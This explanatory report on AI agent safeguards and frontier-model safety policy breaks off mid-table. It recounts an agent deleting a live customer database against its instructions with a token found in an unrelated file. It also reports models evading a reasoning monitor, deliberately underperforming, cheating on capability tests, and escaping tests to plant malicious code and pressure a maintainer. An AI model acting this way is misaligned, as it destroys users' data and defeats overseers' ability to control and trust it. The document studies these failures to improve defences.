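PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. The fullest account of its data loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane. The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database gives this date, and Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement of 23 April. He published his account on 25 April and announced the recovery on 27 April.

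The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice version of the system. Its instructions were never to run destructive commands in Git, a version-control program, unless the user explicitly asked.

The agent found that a login credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Deleting it required an access token, a kind of password for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to send one delete request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer database, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

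On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway could restore the deleted database because it kept separate disaster backups at another site. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the restoration itself took about an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway apparently recovered everything.

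A different safeguard could have interrupted the sequence at each step.

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete a volume despite its instructions | A technical rule that blocks deletions |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that hides files the task doesn't need |
| The token could delete data | A token that can only manage web addresses |
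| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay, or confirmation by a person |
| The visible backups disappeared too | Backups that the token cannot reach |

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations or environments. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab states that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. That option limits where a token works, but Crane also needed to limit what it could do. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had mistaken the live system for the practice one.

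Railway has since changed its system so that every deletion waits 48 hours and can be cancelled. Its website already had that delay, but the interface the agent used did not.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes such an explanation in response to a question. The quoted rule also shows that a list of forbidden commands can omit a dangerous one, since it mentioned only Git commands and did not cover a request to a hosting company.

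### Instructions and barriers

An AI agent may not follow even a well-written instruction. Anthropic explains that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while the surrounding software enforces permission rules regardless of what Claude tries. If a rule forbids deletion, the software does not run a delete command.

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and tested it on a dummy inbox. On the real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. Yue later explained that the inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. Claude Code can lose instructions in a similar way. Its automated check follows a request such as "don't push", but the request can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic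 therefore recommends a technical rule for anything that must never happen.

Many written instructions for AI agents have no matching technical control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared written security rules for Claude Code with its built-in controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches they checked, so the true share may be nearer 6%. For example, a permission rule can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what a file contains.

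No single safeguard covers all these failures, so developers combine several:

- Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do with any command.
- A sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, limits the files and websites it can reach.
- An allowlist lets known harmless actions run without a check.
- An automated check compares other actions with the user's request.
- Human approval settles the few that need a person's knowledge or consent.
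- Separate backups repair damage that the other layers failed to prevent.

Limited credentials, sandboxes and backups work without anyone having to judge whether the agent is right, which makes them the best protection against a catastrophic mistake. But they can't prevent every mistake, since an agent that is allowed to send emails can send the wrong one. Some users also give agents far more access than the agents need. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly had access to the production server and wiped a finished season.

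### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code combines an allowlist with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and is now the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, although users and organisations can choose another mode.

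Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run without a check. They include tools that only read or search, and specific commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The second tier covers edits to files in the project folder, which also run without a check. This is reasonable if the folder has version control, because the user can see and reverse each change. Without version control, the user could lose work permanently.

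Everything else goes to the classifier, including most system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The original version had more than twenty blocking rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The current defaults let an agent delete a job it created earlier in the same session, but not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session.

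The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's arguments for them. First, a quick filter decides whether an action might be dangerous and blocks it if in doubt. The classifier then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
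| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases of excess initiative | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step cuts the harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40, but also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that stops at every twelfth step would be hard to use, and people might turn the check off.

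The 17% is nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. A safeguard that misses 17% of dangerous actions does not meet even the lowest engineering reliability grade. Independent tests have also found that automated permission checks miss some dangerous actions.

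In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Better detection of danger would not solve this problem, because the uncertainty is about what the user wanted.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer method, so after a mistaken block it usually has to make just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule, which the software applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

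### Do people catch more than the classifier?

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users for approval before running most commands. This can cause approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users' attempts to avoid the requests are better evidence. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a system command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

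*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information; some cases involved both. Such a request may show a short, familiar command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

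Anthropic tested human review in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each did coding work in an environment built for the study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one normal approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

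| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Missed by the classifier alone: 1,053 − 937 = 116

Missed by both: 116 − 6 = 110

Using a tester and the classifier together would therefore have left 110 misses, compared with 116 for the classifier alone and 910 for a tester alone. If their mistakes were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

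Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Fatigue explains the decline, but not why even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Unlike the doctors and recruiters who deferred to an AI's advice, the testers had no recommendation to follow. The testers may have assumed that a request in a test environment was safe, or not understood the command.

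The experiment probably underestimates how well careful developers would do. Testers had no project of their own to lose and lacked the knowledge that helps a developer notice when a command will affect the wrong system. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The test also favored the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier did worse on the 52 real cases, where it was often hard to tell whether the user had agreed. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that routine approval can fail badly, but not a reliable estimate of how often an experienced engineer would miss a command that threatens their own database.

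Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

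People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action, another relied on automated review, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

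The published figures imply that people who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the excess actions, the automated review about 54%, and the standing rules about 40%. These participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw technical commands and sometimes more than 50 requests. Human review may therefore work reasonably well when requests are few and easy to understand.

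The standing rules did badly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead did so after participants approved them when asked. A "never" rule would have stopped those actions. Salerno and colleagues add that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

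### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex normally works with internet access turned off and can change files only in the current workspace. Codex can act freely within these limits but must ask before going beyond them. It also always needs approval to use another company's tool for an action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive.

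By default, these requests go to the user, who can choose to send most of them to a separate AI reviewer through a feature called Auto-review. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
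| Runs without review | Reading, project edits and specific approved commands | Most actions inside the sandbox |
| Reviewer by default | AI classifier | User |
| Absolute limit | "Deny" rules set by the user or organisation | Sandbox limits, unless someone grants an exception |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, people would have answered 720 requests instead of three.

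The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of dangerous actions in a test of excess initiative, compared with 17% for Claude Code. These figures do not show which check is safer, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees and cannot reliably stop a model that hides its intentions. It also does not cover what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the user's work.

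Codex's default settings would probably have interrupted the PocketOS agent, because the agent would have needed permission to contact Railway. But under manual approval, the outcome would have depended on whether Crane recognised the request as a threat to the live database. The rule for destructive tools works only if the tool's maker has labelled the action correctly.

### When should a person decide?

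Despite the experiment, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense if they review a few important actions instead of hundreds of routine ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people consider a proposal more carefully when they can see its purpose. The experiment did not test selective review, so the benefit of such review remains unproven.

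Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Its February study found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These results suggest they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work.

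That is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for irreversible actions. Nobody could reasonably have interrupted the PocketOS deletion within nine seconds. If about 0.8% of actions really are irreversible, a person would have to approve about eight in every thousand, few enough to read properly. But the system must first recognise which actions are irreversible, and the PocketOS agent acted as if the volume held only practice data.

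The request should therefore describe the action's effect as well as the command. "Delete the live database of 2,000 customers" is much easier to judge than a string of letters that identifies a volume. Crane proposes that the person type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so the agent can't complete the confirmation itself.

For the customer-database assistant from the first section, sensible rules might look like this:

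| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records needed for a report | Run | It changes nothing and the data stays inside |
| Edit a draft report | Run | Version control can restore it |
| Correct one customer's address | Automated check | The change is small but affects a shared record |
| Send the customer list to a new address | Block unless the user names the list and the recipient | Nobody can recall the data |
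| Delete closed accounts | Ask a person | A mistake could destroy live records |
| Delete backups or change its own permissions | Always block | It would remove other safeguards |

Suppose the company expects to delete 300 closed accounts, but the assistant leaves out the condition that limits the command to closed accounts. If the approval request shows that the command will delete 40,000 accounts, the administrator can spot the mistake without understanding the code.

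## When do a model's own abilities call for safeguards?

A general-purpose model needs safeguards of its own when someone could use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, whatever its customers bought it for. The assistant that maintains a company's customer database may run on a model that can also find unknown flaws in a web browser. Requiring a person to approve deletions protects the company's records, but it doesn't stop a stranger with an account from asking the model to help attack a hospital.

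AI developers test new models for a few dangerous abilities before deploying them, mainly the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. They include AI research because a model that greatly speeds it up could bring about the other two dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

### Thresholds and the people who apply them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (revised July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

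| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: helps people with basic training create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop new ones, or does the work without people |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: without human help, exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carries out new kinds of attack on them |
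| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm and also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

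Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of them. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels in certain fields.

Company insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee known as the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust need to approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the risk that competitors pose regardless of what Anthropic does. At OpenAI, a group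 of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls Google DeepMind's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

The companies have also made their promises conditional. Before February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

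The argument has some force, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, no developer will stop at a threshold. Anthropic partly answers this by promising to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Such evidence will be hard to get, since competitors don't publish what they are about to build. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, found that eight included conditions for halting development, while twelve included accountability arrangements.

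### Which safeguards follow

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again:

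Chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds: 1 − 0.915²⁰ = 83%

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are, and an attempt that gets past the model still has to get past any other safeguards. But the figure shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

The next layer consists of classifiers, which scan what the user asks and what the model answers, and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. In 2024, Anthropic published plans to add slower, more thorough checks after the conversation and a procedure for quickly blocking each new jailbreak (Anthropic, 2026). Even good classifiers have gaps. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many requests) for the best-defended systems.

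A strict classifier also blocks harmless questions. Anthropic reduced the effect of these mistakes on users when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards flag questions in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model answers them. A biology student with an innocent question therefore still gets an answer, which lets Anthropic set the classifier cautiously.

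Developers can use account checks to loosen or tighten safeguards for particular users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI makes its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

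These safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without classifiers or account checks and retrain it not to refuse. Anthropic's plans for protecting them included requiring several people to approve an employee's temporary access and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Developers who publish their weights can't use most of these safeguards. They can still remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked for open models of proteins, though further training might restore the missing knowledge.

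The safeguards a model needs depend on which abilities it has. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, High capability in biology triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while High capability in AI research triggers only security controls. This difference makes sense if the main danger from a model that is good at AI research is theft of the model.

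### Biology

Anthropic introduced its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the lower threshold. The company treats its later models as having reached that threshold. These include Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) was published in September 2026.

The higher threshold is more contentious. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability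 before it happened.

Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that gives attackers significant help but can't replace such a specialist is below the threshold.

Anthropic revised this definition on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, to make it fit the danger more closely. There may be good reasons for the new wording, and there is no evidence that it changed the verdict. Still, a company that redefines a threshold shortly before judging a new model should publish the verdict under both definitions.

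The best experimental evidence concerns novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the whole core set of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five people). The difference was not statistically significant.

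The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against a dramatic effect, such as a fivefold increase, but are compatible with a modest improvement or none.

The study also tested models from mid-2025 and people with little experience, so it doesn't show how much Mythos 5.2 could help trained scientists, which is what the higher threshold concerns. The results suggest that Anthropic may have introduced safeguards earlier than the models of that time required. Acting on a mere possibility is still reasonable here, because a safeguard that comes a year late could contribute to an epidemic, which is much worse than inconveniencing some students and researchers by acting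 a year early.

### Cyberattacks

Evidence in cybersecurity is stronger, because testers can have a model attack a copy of a network and see whether it gets in. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. In one assessment, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

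A government test supports that classification. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for Utah's prescriptions. The median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

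The attack was easier than a real one because no security team was watching, an error in the setup gave the models a head start, and AISI had turned the cyber safeguards off. The results therefore measure what the model can do, not what a member of the public can get it to do. Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. It used real software and hardware, and the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but none of the "elite" ones.

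Even so, the ability probably justifies strict safeguards. A company whose network is weaker than the simulated one can't count on having a better security team. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use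 it for advanced security work.

The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did before release. But the 2025 framework had not specified which safeguards a Critical model would need, so the company had less than four weeks between the first warning and the release to choose and test them. OpenAI also decided for itself that they were sufficient. If the safeguards had been agreed before the model existed, outsiders could have checked them more easily, and it would have been harder for OpenAI to adjust them to fit a launch date.

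A Critical model could also attack systems without anyone asking it to. The evidence on this conflicts. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks hide malicious code in software that other people install. The scenarios differed, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that good behaviour in the developer's tests does not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere.

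OpenAI's second line of defence is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra reveals less in this reasoning than Sol did and can sometimes evade the monitor when testers tell it to.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the hardest to measure because it can depend on the pace of progress across the field rather than on what one model can do. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together make training 9 times as effective in a normal year, so a year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

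Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule this out, and admitted in February 2026 that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. In July, it still judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

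On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole, so Anthropic could accept the estimate and still deny that it had observed a doubling. Using a forecast allows safeguards to start before the dangerous model exists, but outsiders cannot check a forecast without the evidence behind it. Anthropic left most of what METR considered most informative out of the published assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

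Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, testing its models systematically for harmful goals, and pursuing ambitious projects to protect their weights. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version and may publish its opinion. For anyone who doubts the company's judgement, this review is the most valuable safeguard. However, it is required only for a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's statement was about expected progress, so the company could argue that none of its present models qualifies. It would do better to apply the rule now, since METR criticised the kind of report that the review is meant to check.

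### What the law requires

Laws on advanced models mostly start from computing power. They count the basic arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers estimate with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (its weights) on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That model would come under the strictest EU rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can try to show that a model above this threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers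 a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must examine four risks in particular: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It must set out in advance which levels of risk it considers acceptable, and explain its reasoning to the Commission before releasing a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the example. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model's risks, and normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

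SB 53 makes companies' voluntary commitments legally binding without dictating what they must be, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of that policy is not necessarily a breach of the law. There is no federal equivalent yet, though members of Congress have proposed several.

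South Korea also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Above that level, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. These duties are separate from South Korea's rules on high-impact uses, and a system can fall under both.

### Compute or measured capability?

A compute threshold is easy to apply and doesn't require agreement on what "significantly helps" means. The developer knows roughly how much compute training will use before it begins, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

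The main weakness of a compute threshold is that producing the same ability takes less computation over time. Anthropic's policy includes an example in which training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. After three years, it would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds but be just as dangerous. Regulators could lower the thresholds every year, but the rules would then cover more and more harmless models.

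Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when allowed more computing power during a test, so two customers can get very different abilities from the same model. A small model specialised for biology may also be more useful to an attacker than a large model that mostly writes office documents.

Measured capability is a more direct sign of danger, but testers can get it wrong. They may not try hard enough to bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this. A model can also distort the result. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests, and OpenAI found that, when told to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. Capability tests also come late, when the company has already paid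 for the model and wants to sell it.

A sensible rule would use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the results to decide which safeguards they need. EU law comes closest to this. Such a rule would still miss small specialised models unless regulators look for them separately, and it would give limited protection once someone publishes a capable model's weights. AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

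### When the test itself is dangerous

Testers measure what a model can do by switching off its safeguards, giving it hacking tools and telling it to attack. If the test environment has a gap, only the model's own restraint keeps it from reaching systems outside the test. Such tests went wrong at several organisations in 2026.

OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber test. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their environment was real, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar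 incidents with models from Meta and Google.

Government testers at AISI had the same problem in July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm. It later repeated the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

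This result makes it less likely that the models attacked only because they believed nobody could get hurt. It also means a clearer instruction would not have been a reliable safeguard. Like the boiler's pressure switch, the safeguard has to be independent of the AI. Here, that means a test network with no route to the internet, designed so that one broken component doesn't open a way out.

OpenAI adopted such a rule after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and monitoring of all training and tests in which capable models use tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. AISI has also tightened its test environment, and acknowledged in October that work remained.

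Monitoring is useful but slow compared with the models. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity. The resulting hour would be short enough to interrupt even the fastest attack on AISI's hardest network, but far too long to prevent the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

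## Which functions are banned or reserved for people?

Lawmakers ban an AI function, or reserve the decision for a person, when they believe safeguards alone can't make it acceptable. A tool that scores CVs is legal in the EU as long as the provider and the employer meet their duties. In California, an insurer's software may sort claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Except for medical or safety reasons, an EU employer may not use software to infer employees' emotions from their faces, even if a manager checks the results.

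Reserving a decision for a person is stricter than requiring human oversight. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a system may act as long as someone can override or stop it. If the law reserves the decision, the system can only advise until a person decides. For example, the AI Act's preamble says that AI may support a judge but must not replace the judge's final decision.

### Why safeguards may not be enough

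One reason for stricter treatment is that some harm can't be undone, such as a missile strike on the wrong building or the spread of an intimate picture that thousands of people have copied. But governments allow automated driving even though cars can also kill, so irreversible harm doesn't justify a ban by itself.

The case for a ban is stronger if a function does harm even when it works properly, as with an app that turns a colleague's holiday photograph into a nude. A better model makes the picture more convincing, so improving the app to pass accuracy tests would only make it more effective for abuse.

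Some people argue that certain decisions need a responsible person, however accurate the machine is. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons, and a court can try an officer who orders an unlawful attack, but neither can hold software to account. This argument depends on the person actually making the decision, and the experiments on human review suggest that many people defer to the machine.

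### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans ten practices. The first eight in the table have been illegal since February 2025 and the last two since 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
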